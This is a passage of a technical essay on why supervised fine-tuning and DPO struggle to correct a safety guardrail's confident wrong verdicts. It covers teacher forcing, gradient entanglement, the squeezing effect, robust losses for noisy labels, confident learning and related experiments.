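SFT computes the probability of each token given the correct text before it, which is called teacher forcing. In use, the guardrail continues from text it wrote itself. Suppose that on the process question it reasons about violence 95 percent of the time and then writes "unsafe" at a margin of −7. The other 5 percent of the time, it reasons about software and writes "safe" at a margin of +5. It would then answer correctly in about 5 percent of rollouts.

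The SFT example contains the reasoning about software, followed by the label "safe". Given that reasoning, the model already assigns the label a probability of 99.3 percent, so the gradient on the label's logit is only 0.007 in size. The guardrail can therefore be confidently wrong in use even though its training loss on the label is close to zero.

SFT can still correct the error earlier in the output, at the word where the two lines of reasoning diverge. The correct word has a probability of 5 percent there, so the push is 0.95. If training raises that probability to 95 percent, the guardrail will be right in 94 percent of rollouts. But SFT has not trained the verdict that follows the reasoning about violence, so if a reworded question brings that reasoning back, the guardrail may make the same confident error.

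DPO also uses teacher forcing, as Ren and Sutherland (2024) point out in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. It trains on the guardrail's wrong reasoning only if the rejected output contains that reasoning, as it does when developers build pairs from the guardrail's own rollouts. Training then lowers the probability of the words that led to the error and the probability of "unsafe" following them. A rejected output from another model may contain reasoning that this guardrail never produces. DPO's advantage therefore comes from the data, although a preference loss is a natural way to use wrong rollouts, which ordinary SFT has to discard.

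These numbers are hypothetical, and the closest measurement is ambiguous. In Na's experiment, resampling a guardrail's reasoning rarely changed its verdict. This could be because the model nearly always produces the same line of reasoning, or because its verdict hardly depends on its reasoning.

### Shared tokens cancel in DPO

DPO avoids dilution when the chosen and rejected outputs are identical up to the verdict. An output's log-probability is a sum of one term per token, and each term depends only on the text up to that token. If both outputs begin with the same 300 tokens of reasoning, those 300 terms are equal and cancel when DPO subtracts one sum from the other. The loss is then the same as the DPO loss on a one-word verdict, with the whole gradient on the label.

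SFT can do the same if the developer leaves the reasoning tokens out of the loss. Neither method then corrects the reasoning. If the shared reasoning supports the conclusion that the process question is dangerous, the guardrail learns to write "safe" after an argument for "unsafe".

Identical tokens after the verdict don't cancel, because the text before them differs. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what one DPO step does to two outputs that differ in a single word. In their simplified model, the tokens before that word keep their probabilities, to a first approximation, and the chosen word becomes more likely. The tokens after it become less likely in the chosen output if they were more predictable there than in the rejected one.

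They checked this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The correct output became more likely when the outputs were just "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when they were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment". A longer shared ending lowered its probability further. If a guardrail writes a category or an explanation after its verdict, DPO could likewise improve the verdict while making the full correct output less likely.

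### Prompts that share a keyword

Even a one-word verdict shares its weights with the verdicts on other prompts. In a linear guardrail with two features, for example, the word "kill" might be a feature of size 1 in both harmful and harmless prompts. The thing to be killed might be a feature of size 0.1, positive in harmful prompts, where it is a person, and negative in harmless ones, where it is a program. A feature's size scales both how fast its weight changes and how much that weight affects the margin, so the weak feature changes the margin 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times as fast as the keyword does. This is true of any loss on the margin, including cross-entropy and DPO.

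At the start, the guardrail relies only on the keyword and flags every prompt containing "kill" with a logit difference of 7. It therefore flags the harmful prompts correctly but also flags the process question, which is a mistake. The table shows what happens under plain gradient descent when the gradients from all examples are summed.

| Training examples | Loss | Time until the harmless verdict is right | Margin on harmful prompts at that time |
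|---|---|---|---|
| 1 harmful, 1 harmless | Cross-entropy | 11 | +0.2 |
| 1 harmful, 1 harmless | DPO, β = 0.1 | 8,600 | +14 |
| 9 harmful, 1 harmless | Cross-entropy | 100 | +2.8 |
| 9 harmful, 1 harmless | DPO, β = 0.1 | 17,000 | +40 |

With one prompt of each kind, cross-entropy corrects the process question in slightly more than the 8 units it takes when training on that question alone. But it does this by unlearning the keyword, which lowers confidence on the harmful prompt from 99.91 to about 55 percent. Raising confidence in both verdicts to 90 percent depends on the weak feature and takes about 510 units.

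With nine harmful prompts for every harmless one, the keyword's weight first settles near 2.2, where the small gradients from the nine harmful prompts balance the large gradient from the harmless one. At that weight, the guardrail still assigns a 90 percent probability to the process question being unsafe, and it keeps misclassifying the question until the weak feature's weight has grown enough. A developer who stopped training before that would conclude that SFT had made the guardrail less confident in its error without correcting it.

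DPO does much worse on the error but protects the correct verdicts. Its first push is equal on every pair, so with one prompt of each kind, the pushes on the keyword cancel exactly and the whole correction has to come from the weak feature. With a nine-to-one ratio of prompts, the keyword's weight grows at first, and the margin on the process question drops below −25 before it recovers. Adam would narrow these gaps because it scales each weight's steps separately. This would cancel most of the factor β and cut the weak feature's handicap from 100 to about 10, if that feature had a weight of its own.

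In a deep network, the counterpart of shared features is a similarity between gradients. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one training step on another input as

Δ log p(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

Here η is the learning rate and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of the training example x. The kernel K measures how much a weight update on x changes the logits of x′, and A converts those changes into changes in log-probability. In the paper's example with handwritten digits, training on a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9.

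*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kernel during safety training. The study trained three small base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models resisted over 90 percent of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose above 20 percent. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing one ordinary prompt also reached about 10 percent partway through training.

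The kernel between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes started high and stayed high throughout SFT, which supports the idea that the two kinds of prompt share strong features. It is weaker evidence about whether SFT can separate them, because the training data contained no harmless lookalikes. Before safety training, Lu and colleagues added a stage that pushes the two kinds of prompt apart in an intermediate layer. In the linear example, this would be equivalent to enlarging the weak feature, which would help either loss.

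### Clipping, adapters and early stopping

Many training runs clip gradients, which means that if a batch's gradient is longer than a set limit, often 1, the training code shortens it to that limit. With a limit of 1, if a confident error gives a batch a gradient of length 20, clipping scales that gradient to a twentieth of its length. The error still contributes the same share of the batch's gradient, but the batch has less influence relative to other batches than it would without clipping. Clipping can affect both SFT and DPO because it acts on the gradient after the loss is computed.

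Clipping the loss itself can do more damage. When Agand counted the label 50 times, the model swung from predicting "Fake" for everything at one step to "Found" for everything at the next. Agand attributed this to the very large loss on confidently wrong predictions, and capped the loss. But the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the margin never exceeds 1, however large the loss becomes, so the factor of 50 seems a likelier cause. For the two main labels, the cap applies once the correct label's probability falls below 0.7 percent, a margin of about −5 if only two labels matter. A capped loss is flat, so according to the formula a verdict with a margin of −7 would produce no gradient, which would leave in place the errors that a developer most wants to remove.

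Low-rank adapters (LoRA), a common way to reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning, freeze the original weights and train a small correction to each weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, and it can change the matrix in only 16 independent directions. Correcting one confident error needs very few directions, so a low rank should matter mainly when a developer has many unrelated errors to correct. Islam and colleagues used rank 16 and still beat fully fine-tuned guardrails in most comparisons, which suggests the limit isn't severe. The same limit applies when DPO trains the adapter.

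Early stopping could leave confident errors in place even when the loss works as intended. Developers often stop training when the average loss on held-out examples no longer improves. One error at a margin of −7 among 1,000 one-word verdicts adds only 0.007 to that average, or about 0.00002 if each verdict comes with 300 tokens of reasoning. The average can be low even when many verdicts are wrong, as with Agand's first model, whose verdicts were nearly random.

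Stopping DPO at the right time is harder still. In a study of video captioning, Dang, Ye and colleagues (*SynPO*, 2025) found that DPO's usual low learning rates made its weight updates less than a tenth as large as those of SFT. They argue that DPO works partly because these small updates keep the model close to where it started. Their DPO model outperformed the SFT model at first, but became worse than the SFT model with more training.

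### The squeezing effect

Part of DPO's decline with longer training may come from its effect on outputs outside the preference pair. When training lowers the probability of one output, the probability of others must rise. Ren and Sutherland showed that the increase goes mainly to whichever other output was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect and proved it for multiclass logistic regression.

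Suppose three possible outputs have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and one gradient step of size 1 lowers the third output's probability. The step subtracts 1 from the third output's logit and adds each output's original probability to its own logit. The new probabilities are 95.6, 4.3 and 0.2 percent. The second output has lost about half its probability, although the step did not target it. The effect is stronger when one output already dominates and when the rejected output was unlikely to begin with.

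One-word verdicts largely avoid this problem. In a confident error, the rejected label is the most likely output, so most of the probability it loses goes to the runner-up, which is usually the correct label. DPO also raises the chosen label at the same position, where the side effects of raising one label and lowering the other cancel exactly, so only those two labels' logits change. For example, if three outputs start at 90, 9 and 1 percent, and the 9 percent output is chosen and the 1 percent output rejected, a combined step gives 78.4, 21.3 and 0.3 percent. In longer outputs, the side effects no longer cancel after the first differing word, because the two changes then act on different contexts.

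Ren and Sutherland tested long outputs by running DPO on chat data with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both and unrelated text all became less likely. But the log-probability summed over the most likely token at each position of the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Under SFT, the log-probability of the chosen response itself rose more slowly, from −130 to −90. DPO had mostly strengthened whatever the model already favoured, which could include a confident error on a prompt outside the training pairs.

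To fix this, they ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, which made the rejected ones more likely. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of the ordinary pipeline in 69 percent of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge, and in 60 percent with Claude. This is also a reason to use the guardrail's own wrong rollouts as rejected outputs, since they are already likely under the model.

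Even those become unlikely as training succeeds. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore weakens the gradient that lowers a rejected response's probability once that probability is very low. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where penalties on unlikely tokens concentrate probability on the most likely one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, with a score meant to identify harmful tokens before an update.

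### Gradient entanglement

As in Yin and colleagues' example, DPO's loss can fall while the chosen output becomes less likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues worked out when this happens. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs with respect to the weights. After one small step,

Δ log p(y⁺) ≈ C ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ ),

Δ log p(y⁻) ≈ C ( g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² ),

where C is a positive number that includes the learning rate, β and DPO's weight on the pair. Each change depends on the other output's gradient through the inner product g⁺·g⁻, which is large when the two outputs rely on the same weights in similar ways. They call this gradient entanglement. The chosen output gains only if the inner product is smaller than ‖g⁺‖², and the rejected one loses only if it is smaller than ‖g⁻‖².

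For example, let ‖g⁺‖² be 4, ‖g⁻‖² be 9 and the inner product 5. In units of C, the log-probability of the chosen output falls by 1 and that of the rejected output falls by 4. The gap grows by 3, but the chosen output becomes less likely. If the squared lengths are swapped, both log-probabilities rise, by 4 for the chosen output and 1 for the rejected one. In safety training, an unsafe response could therefore become more likely while the loss improves.

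Yuan, Zeng and colleagues found that DPO lowered the likelihood of both the chosen and rejected outputs in Mistral 7B on the summarisation dataset TL;DR, and that the gradient was often larger for the rejected output. Dang and colleagues also found that the gradient for rejected captions came to dominate as training continued. Researchers studying refusal training call the drop in the chosen output's likelihood "likelihood displacement".

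Adding an SFT term on the chosen output can correct this if the term has the right strength. Suppose the push on the chosen output is r times the push on the rejected one. With the numbers above, the chosen output becomes more likely only if r is above 1.25, and the rejected one becomes less likely only if r is below 1.8. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suggest setting r to the ratio of the two gradient lengths, which is 1.5 here and satisfies both conditions. In their tests, the four losses with an explicit term for the chosen output made that output more likely.

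For single-token outputs, they proved that the inner product is negative in a model that trains only its last layer and starts with equal probabilities on several tokens. A confident error starts far from equal probabilities, but in such a last-layer model, a DPO update at a single position raises only the chosen label's logit and lowers only the rejected label's. The correct label therefore gains probability whatever the starting margin, so entanglement is a risk mainly for guardrails that write reasoning or explanations.

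### Why early tokens get most of the gradient

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, proved that both SFT and DPO can concentrate their gradient on the first tokens of an output. They assume that once a response has begun as a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model continues it with near certainty, so that every next token after some position has a probability above 1 − ε. When one token has nearly all the probability, changes in the logits barely affect the softmax output, so the gradient of the token probabilities at those positions is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). For ε = 0.0001, √(2ε) is about 0.014.

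The suppression applies to both losses because each loss's gradient is built from the gradients of individual token probabilities. It also provably persists over a fixed number of training steps if the learning rate is small enough. Training then changes how a response begins and leaves later positions close to the base model, and DPO has no advantage over likelihood fine-tuning in this respect.

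Lyu and colleagues' measurements support a weaker version of their assumption. On 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful response, they recorded the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each next token. It rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. They call this a soft analogue of the assumption, since many wordings can continue the same response. At ε = 0.5, the bound is larger than any gradient a softmax can produce, so the theorem doesn't apply. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy gradient on its logit is still half its maximum.

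The effect on a guardrail depends on where it writes the verdict. After correct reasoning that clearly implies "safe", the label is a late and predictable token, so SFT produces little gradient there, as with teacher forcing. If the guardrail writes "unsafe" even after correct reasoning, the assumption fails at the label, and cross-entropy produces a gradient of nearly full strength there. Agand's model writes its verdict first, where the theorem predicts the largest gradient. It was still barely better than chance until Agand raised the label's weight, so writing the label early does not prevent the tokens that follow from diluting its gradient.

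## Experiments with wrong labels and robust losses

When a classifier confidently disagrees with a label, cross-entropy pushes it toward that label just as hard whether the label is right or wrong, and wrong labels are common. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports on ten common test sets in which an algorithm picked out suspicious labels and people checked them. On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. In the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the figure was 6 percent.

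At such rates, wrong labels could cause most confident disagreements. Suppose a guardrail is confidently right on 90 percent of examples and confidently wrong on 1 percent, and 3.3 percent of labels are wrong regardless of what the guardrail predicts. Wrong labels then cause confident disagreements on about 3 percent of all examples, and the guardrail's own errors cause them on about 1 percent. If a developer collected these cases and trained hard on them, about three quarters would teach the guardrail a mistake. That share would be lower if annotators erred mainly on prompts that also confuse the guardrail.

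### Networks fit correct labels first

Research on noisy labels treats strong disagreement between a network's prediction and a label as a warning sign because of the order in which networks learn. Zhang and Sabuncu observed this order in 2018 when they tested generalized cross-entropy, their compromise between cross-entropy and absolute error. They used small images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes of photographs, and Fashion-MNIST, which has 10 classes of clothing. They corrupted a fixed share of the training and validation labels, trained the same network from scratch with each loss, and measured accuracy on test images with correct labels. They repeated every experiment five times.

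Under cross-entropy, the network first learned patterns that carried over to the test images, and only later fitted the wrong labels. With 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, the average probability it assigned to the wrong labels stayed small at first and then grew quickly. Arpit and colleagues had reported the same order in 2017. This is probably because correct labels follow patterns common to many images, while a network has to memorise each random label separately. A very low probability for the given label partway through training therefore suggests that the label is wrong.

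Robust losses give little gradient to examples whose labels have low probability under the model. One of them, the truncated loss, drops an example altogether once that probability falls below 0.5. The table shows some of Zhang and Sabuncu's test accuracies, in percent. In the first three columns of results, a wrong label could be any other class. In the last, they moved labels between similar classes, such as cat and dog.

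| Loss | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-10, 80% wrong | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% noise between similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9 | 53.8 | 48.2 | 80.1 |
| Absolute error | 67.0 | 38.6 | 9.0 | 45.5 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 87.1 | 64.1 | 61.8 | 76.7 |
| Truncated version | 87.6 | 67.9 | 62.6 | 82.3 |

Every figure comes from the epoch (pass through the data) with the best validation accuracy. Cross-entropy therefore had the benefit of early stopping, but the robust losses still beat it by 5 to 14 points on random label noise.

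Absolute error, the most robust of these losses in theory, did worst because the network hardly learned with it. Even with all labels correct on CIFAR-100, its accuracy peaked at 38.29 percent in 2,000 epochs, whereas cross-entropy reached 39.92 percent in seven. An untrained network with 100 classes gives the correct class a probability of about 1 percent. At that probability, the gradient of absolute error is about 0.01 and that of cross-entropy is 0.99. With absolute error, a correct label that the network has not yet learned therefore produces as small a gradient as a wrong label.

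The last column is the most relevant to guardrails. When the wrong labels followed a pattern, generalized cross-entropy did worse than ordinary cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu suspected that the network had become confident in the wrong labels, so low probability no longer distinguished them from correct ones. Safety labels can have the same problem. Annotators may misread one kind of prompt in the same way every time, and with only two classes, every mislabeled example of a class gets the same wrong label. If 40 percent of labels are wrong at random, the right class outnumbers each wrong one by more than 13 to one when there are ten classes, but by only three to two when there are two.

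A robust loss that protects a guardrail from wrong labels also makes its confident errors harder to correct. Under the truncated loss, the correct label for such an error has no effect unless training on other examples first lowers the guardrail's confidence enough.

The networks in the image experiments also had an advantage over a guardrail, because they started from random weights and came to disagree with the wrong labels by learning from correct ones. Zhang and Sabuncu waited 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100 before dropping any examples, because early predictions are unreliable. A guardrail is already confidently wrong before corrective training begins, so dropping examples by probability from the first step would rely on the verdicts that the developer wants to correct.

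### Confident learning

A developer can also use disagreement to find suspicious labels instead of ignoring them. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out a procedure that works with any classifier and any loss:

1. Split the data into parts and train several models, so that every example gets its probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each label, take the examples that carry it and average the probability the models give to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
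3. If an example carries one label but its probability for another reaches that other label's threshold, count it as a likely error. If several labels qualify, choose the most probable.
4. Remove the likely errors and train a new model on the rest, with extra weight for classes that lost many examples.

Separate thresholds allow for a model that is generally more confident about one class than another, but the procedure would still discard the process question's correct label, "safe". If prompts labelled "unsafe" get an average probability of 0.92 for that label, the question is above the threshold, because the model gives it a 0.9991 probability of being "unsafe".

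Northcutt and colleagues proved that their method finds label errors exactly under certain conditions, even when the model's probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. They also described separating a model's mistakes from an annotator's as the hard part of the problem. Their theory assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This is hard to believe for safety data, because it would mean that annotators mislabel "kill a Python process" no more often than a request for a bread recipe.

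Training on separate parts of the data does not solve this for guardrails. All the models start from the same pretrained language model, and if that model associates "kill" with danger, each may make the same error on the data it was not trained on. Removing the flagged examples would then delete the ones that could correct the association.

On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors flagged by confident learning did not match those that people recognised. Confident learning is therefore better suited to choosing examples for a person to review than to deleting examples automatically.

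### Losses that discount improbable tokens

Robust losses are being used again to fine-tune language models, for a somewhat different reason. A worked solution to a maths problem contains hundreds of tokens, and many of them could have been different. Cross-entropy pushes the model towards the exact wording, and pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies each token's cross-entropy by the probability the model currently gives that token. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own outputs in proportion to a reward. The paper writes the SFT gradient in this form, with a reward of 1 divided by the target's probability, so an improbable target gets a very large reward. Multiplying by the probability cancels this factor and leaves the same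 gradient as absolute error.

On five mathematics benchmarks, SFT raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, from 15.9 to 18.0 percent, while dynamic fine-tuning on the same data raised it from 15.9 to 31.6 percent. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, dynamic fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 31.2 to 30.1 percent, while SFT raised it to 36.6 percent. Wu and colleagues explain that their method tends to strengthen outputs the model already gives high probability, and they advise against using it for hard examples.

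In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared cross-entropy with losses that give little weight to improbable tokens, including absolute error (written as −p), and identified when each works better, using 8 base models and 27 benchmarks. They estimated how well a model already knew a task from the average probability it gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning.

| Task | Average probability before training | Model | Cross-entropy | −p |
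|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medical questions | about 0.50 | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles with words drawn in text characters | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The last two columns give accuracy in percent. On the puzzles, none of the four models tested produced an exact answer with −p. In general instruction tuning, where only the model size changed, cross-entropy did better than −p at 3 billion parameters but worse at 14 billion.

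In mathematics, Li and colleagues traced most of the harm from cross-entropy to the least probable tenth of the tokens. Leaving out tokens with a probability below 0.2 raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 17.0 to 32.0 percent. Many of these tokens may not matter to the answer. Wu and colleagues found that after dynamic fine-tuning, the least probable tokens were generally punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". A classifier's one-word verdict has no such filler, because its only token is the decision.

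An average over the training set can also mislead a guardrail developer. Suppose a guardrail gives the correct label a probability near 1 on 95 examples and near 0 on five. The average is about 0.95, so the developer would judge the model strong and choose −p, which would leave the five errors almost untouched. Li and colleagues acknowledge that predicted probability is a poor guide to ability when a model hallucinates confidently. Choosing the loss by the average makes sense only if the improbable targets are mostly noise, and in a set of collected errors with checked labels they are not.

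A model may give a token low probability because it is unsure and spreads its probability over many tokens, or because it is nearly certain of a different token. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. The researchers call an improbable target with low entropy a "confident conflict", a category that includes confident errors on one-word verdicts. Their method multiplies each token's cross-entropy by the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens, scaled to between 0 and 1.

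They aimed to limit forgetting, the loss of general ability during specialised training. In a pilot experiment, they left out tokens that ranked in the lowest 15 percent for both entropy and probability, and most of the forgetting disappeared. With the full method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 69.3 on mathematics, against 69.4 with SFT, and its average on general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point, against 4.6 with SFT. Medical training gave a similar result. In training on software tool use, the method reduced forgetting from 6.3 to 3.6 points, but the model scored slightly lower on the task than with SFT.

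With only two labels, entropy adds no information beyond the probability of one label, which determines the whole distribution. The next table shows these methods applied to the process question, with the extra weights treated as constants within each step.

| Method | Gradient at m = −7 | Time to bring the margin to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.999 | 8 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.0074 | 196 |
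| Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning | 0.0024 | about 500 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning, or −p | 0.0009 | 1,110 |
| Cross-entropy without tokens below 0.2 | 0 | never |

An optimiser such as Adam would cancel part of the difference if every example were a confident error. In a mixed batch, the borderline cases would dominate under every method except cross-entropy.

Diao and colleagues also tracked the loss on low-entropy tokens during training, which gives direct evidence on whether SFT stalls. SFT drove the loss towards zero, while the entropy-adaptive method left it roughly unchanged. This contradicts the claim that cross-entropy cannot overcome a confident wrong prediction, at least on the training data. It does not show that the corrections carried over to new inputs.

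Those corrections caused forgetting, but the mathematics score fell to 65.6 when Diao and colleagues avoided them by dropping the 15 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy. The model probably already predicted many of the dropped tokens correctly, and such tokens contribute almost no gradient, so the lost accuracy likely came from dropping tokens where the model confidently disagreed with the label. Diao and colleagues say that their method is unsuitable for replacing outdated facts and will preserve the errors of a model that is confidently wrong. That rules it out as the main loss for correcting a guardrail, although it could be useful on the ordinary examples mixed in to preserve other verdicts.

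### Unreliable preference data

Preference pairs contain wrong labels too. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested training with unreliable SFT examples and unreliable comparisons. A small language model wrote the example answers, and a classifier built from the same model chose between pairs of answers. They then trained a larger model on these examples and comparisons. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and instruction following, which included some unsafe requests that the model should refuse.

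SFT was fairly robust to wrong labels, and the larger models ended up more accurate than the answers they had learned from. DPO then improved these models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. When Ye and colleagues replaced the unreliable comparisons with perfect ones on the mathematics task, DPO improved the same SFT model. DPO could therefore correct errors learned in SFT when the comparisons were right.

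They trace the failure to β. With perfect comparisons, small values worked best because they let the model move far from its starting point. With unreliable comparisons, small values made the model fit the mistakes, and only a fairly large β gave any gain. But a large β also kept the model from changing enough to undo what it had learned in SFT.

The formula for a perfectly trained DPO model shows the same conflict for a single verdict, since a β large enough to protect a correct verdict from wrong labels can also preserve an error that correct labels should fix. If 80 percent of the labels on the process question are "safe", training moves the margin by log(4)/β, or 1.39/β. With β = 0.1 the margin rises from −7 to +6.9, but with β = 1 it rises only to −5.6 and the error remains. The same shift works against the guardrail when it rightly flags a dangerous request at a margin of +7 but 80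 percent of the labels wrongly read "safe". The margin then drops to −6.9 with β = 0.1, while with β = 1 it stays at +5.6 and the verdict remains correct.

Ye and colleagues propose an alternative, iterative label refinement, which uses comparisons to repair the SFT data. They split the data in half, train a model on each half, and have each model answer the prompts it has not seen. An annotator compares each new answer with the old one, and the preferred answer goes into the dataset. Each round changes at most 15 percent of the answers. They then train a fresh copy of the base model on the revised data, so it does not inherit errors from the previous round.

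This method beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. It also beat DPO when human annotators, working under time pressure, wrote 1,000 answers and made 1,000 comparisons per round for each method. In one case, an annotator had described a random forest as unmapped woodland, and another annotator replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. The comparisons were essential, because performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced answers with the models' own without comparing them first.

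If a guardrail answers only "safe" or "unsafe", comparing the two candidate answers means labelling the prompt again. Iterative refinement then amounts to confident learning with a reviewer. Retraining from the base model would remove errors caused by bad fine-tuning labels, but errors already present in the base model would return unless the corrected data overcame them.

Other researchers keep the preference loss and estimate which labels are wrong. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, and Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, start from the same formula. If ε is the chance that someone flipped the label, the loss is

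L = −log[ (1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p) ],

where p is the model's probability for the stated preference. In DPO, p is σ(β(m − m_ref)). RE-PO estimates one ε for each annotator. Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, estimates one for each pair from features such as the length of the responses and how probable the model finds them.

Both methods estimate w, the probability that a label is right given the model and ε. The push on a pair is proportional to w − p. In Cao and colleagues' formulas, w is larger than p as long as the annotator is right more than half the time, so the push weakens but doesn't change direction. This conflicts with their statement that training favours the other answer when w is close to zero. The push does reverse in FA-DPO when ε for a pair exceeds 0.5.

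A flip-aware loss is much safer for confident errors when it measures change from a reference model. With DPO, p starts at one half for every pair, so if ε is 0.1, the process question begins with 80 percent of its usual push. Without a reference, using −log σ(m), p for this question starts at 0.0009. Under the formula, the correct label "safe" then has a 0.8 percent chance of being right, and the flip-aware loss reduces the push from 0.999 to 0.007.

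Training on other examples can still make a correct label look flipped. In the earlier case of nine harmful "kill" prompts for each harmless one, DPO with β = 0.1 initially drove the process question's margin below −25. At −25, p is 0.14 and the estimated chance that "safe" is right drops from 90 to 60 percent. The question needs the strongest push at this point, but it would get only about half as much as under ordinary DPO.

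Both methods brought gains on chat data. Cao and colleagues applied RE-PO to four preference losses and two models and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.5 to 35.5 percent for Mistral-7B and from 40.8 to 44.1 percent for Llama-3-8B. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in a few cases. RE-PO also helped on a dataset with 227 identified annotators, where it could estimate each annotator's reliability. Cao and colleagues warn that RE-PO could treat wrong labels as reliable if the starting model is badly misaligned.

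Xu and colleagues flipped the preference labels on up to 40 percent of the pairs in two datasets. With 40 percent flipped on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chat responses, Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward accuracy of 65.0 percent with DPO and 78.9 percent with FA-DPO. The test favoured FA-DPO because the simulated flips depended on the kind of features it uses to detect them. Neither study tested a guardrail, and reward accuracy can improve while a confident wrong verdict stays wrong.

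### Checking a label before pushing hard

None of these methods can determine from the model's confidence alone whether the model or the label is wrong. That requires outside evidence, most directly a second judgement by someone who sees neither the old label nor the guardrail's classification. This reviewer should apply the policy the guardrail is meant to enforce now, since a label may have been right under an older policy.

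The reviewer must also be more accurate on the disputed examples than the labels being replaced. Ye and colleagues suggest that replacing labels improves the data as long as the annotator chooses correctly more than half the time, but this is too lenient for disputed labels. If 90 percent of the disputed labels are right, a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time will introduce more errors than they remove. A developer can estimate both rates by having experts judge a small sample of the disputed examples.

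If careful reviewers disagree, the prompt is ambiguous and the classifier should not be nearly certain of any label. Cross-entropy training can then use the share of reviewers who chose each label as its target.

Wrong labels that follow a pattern need a different check, because they hurt the robust losses most and a second annotator may repeat them. Before training on the process question, a developer could check how the dataset labels other harmless uses of "kill", and whether the odd labels come from one annotator or one source. This check should come first because once a model has memorised a wrong label, its prediction matches that label and no longer exposes the mistake.

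## Experiments on changing answers a language model is sure of

After a reviewer confirms a label, a developer still has to get the model to give that label. Most experiments on this used factual questions, chat answers, legal questions or code rather than safety classification. Few recorded the model's confidence in each wrong answer before training, so much of the evidence is indirect.

### Examples that SFT leaves unlearned

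*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* examines Qwen, Llama and OLMo models that still got some of their training examples wrong after SFT. The researchers trained each model until its loss stopped falling, turned the training examples into multiple-choice questions and asked each question five times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose the right option in fewer than 20 percent of tries, meaning none of the five. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3 percent of examples were unlearned.

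This figure may be too high because the models had trained on free-form answers and may have struggled with the new format. A model could learn to write a correct definition of deep learning and still pick the wrong one from a list. Five failures also don't prove that a model is confidently wrong, just as three wrong rollouts didn't prove it in DT-Guard.

To find confident errors, the researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions before SFT and flagged those where the model gave a wrong option a probability above an unstated threshold. They write that such errors tend to resist correction, but this is an assumption, because they don't report separate correction rates for confident and mild errors. Testing it would only require grouping the examples by the model's original confidence and counting how many SFT corrected in each group.

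The researchers also sorted the examples the model failed to learn by cause. Conflict with what the model already believed was the smallest of five categories, at 13.2 percent. Missing knowledge accounted for 18.7 percent, forgetting of examples from early in training for 17.4 percent, too little training for 14.6 percent and contradictory training data for 14.1 percent. But they identified conflicts by looking for a large difference between the model's predictions before and after SFT. An error that SFT left unchanged would show almost no difference, so this count could miss the most stubborn cases.

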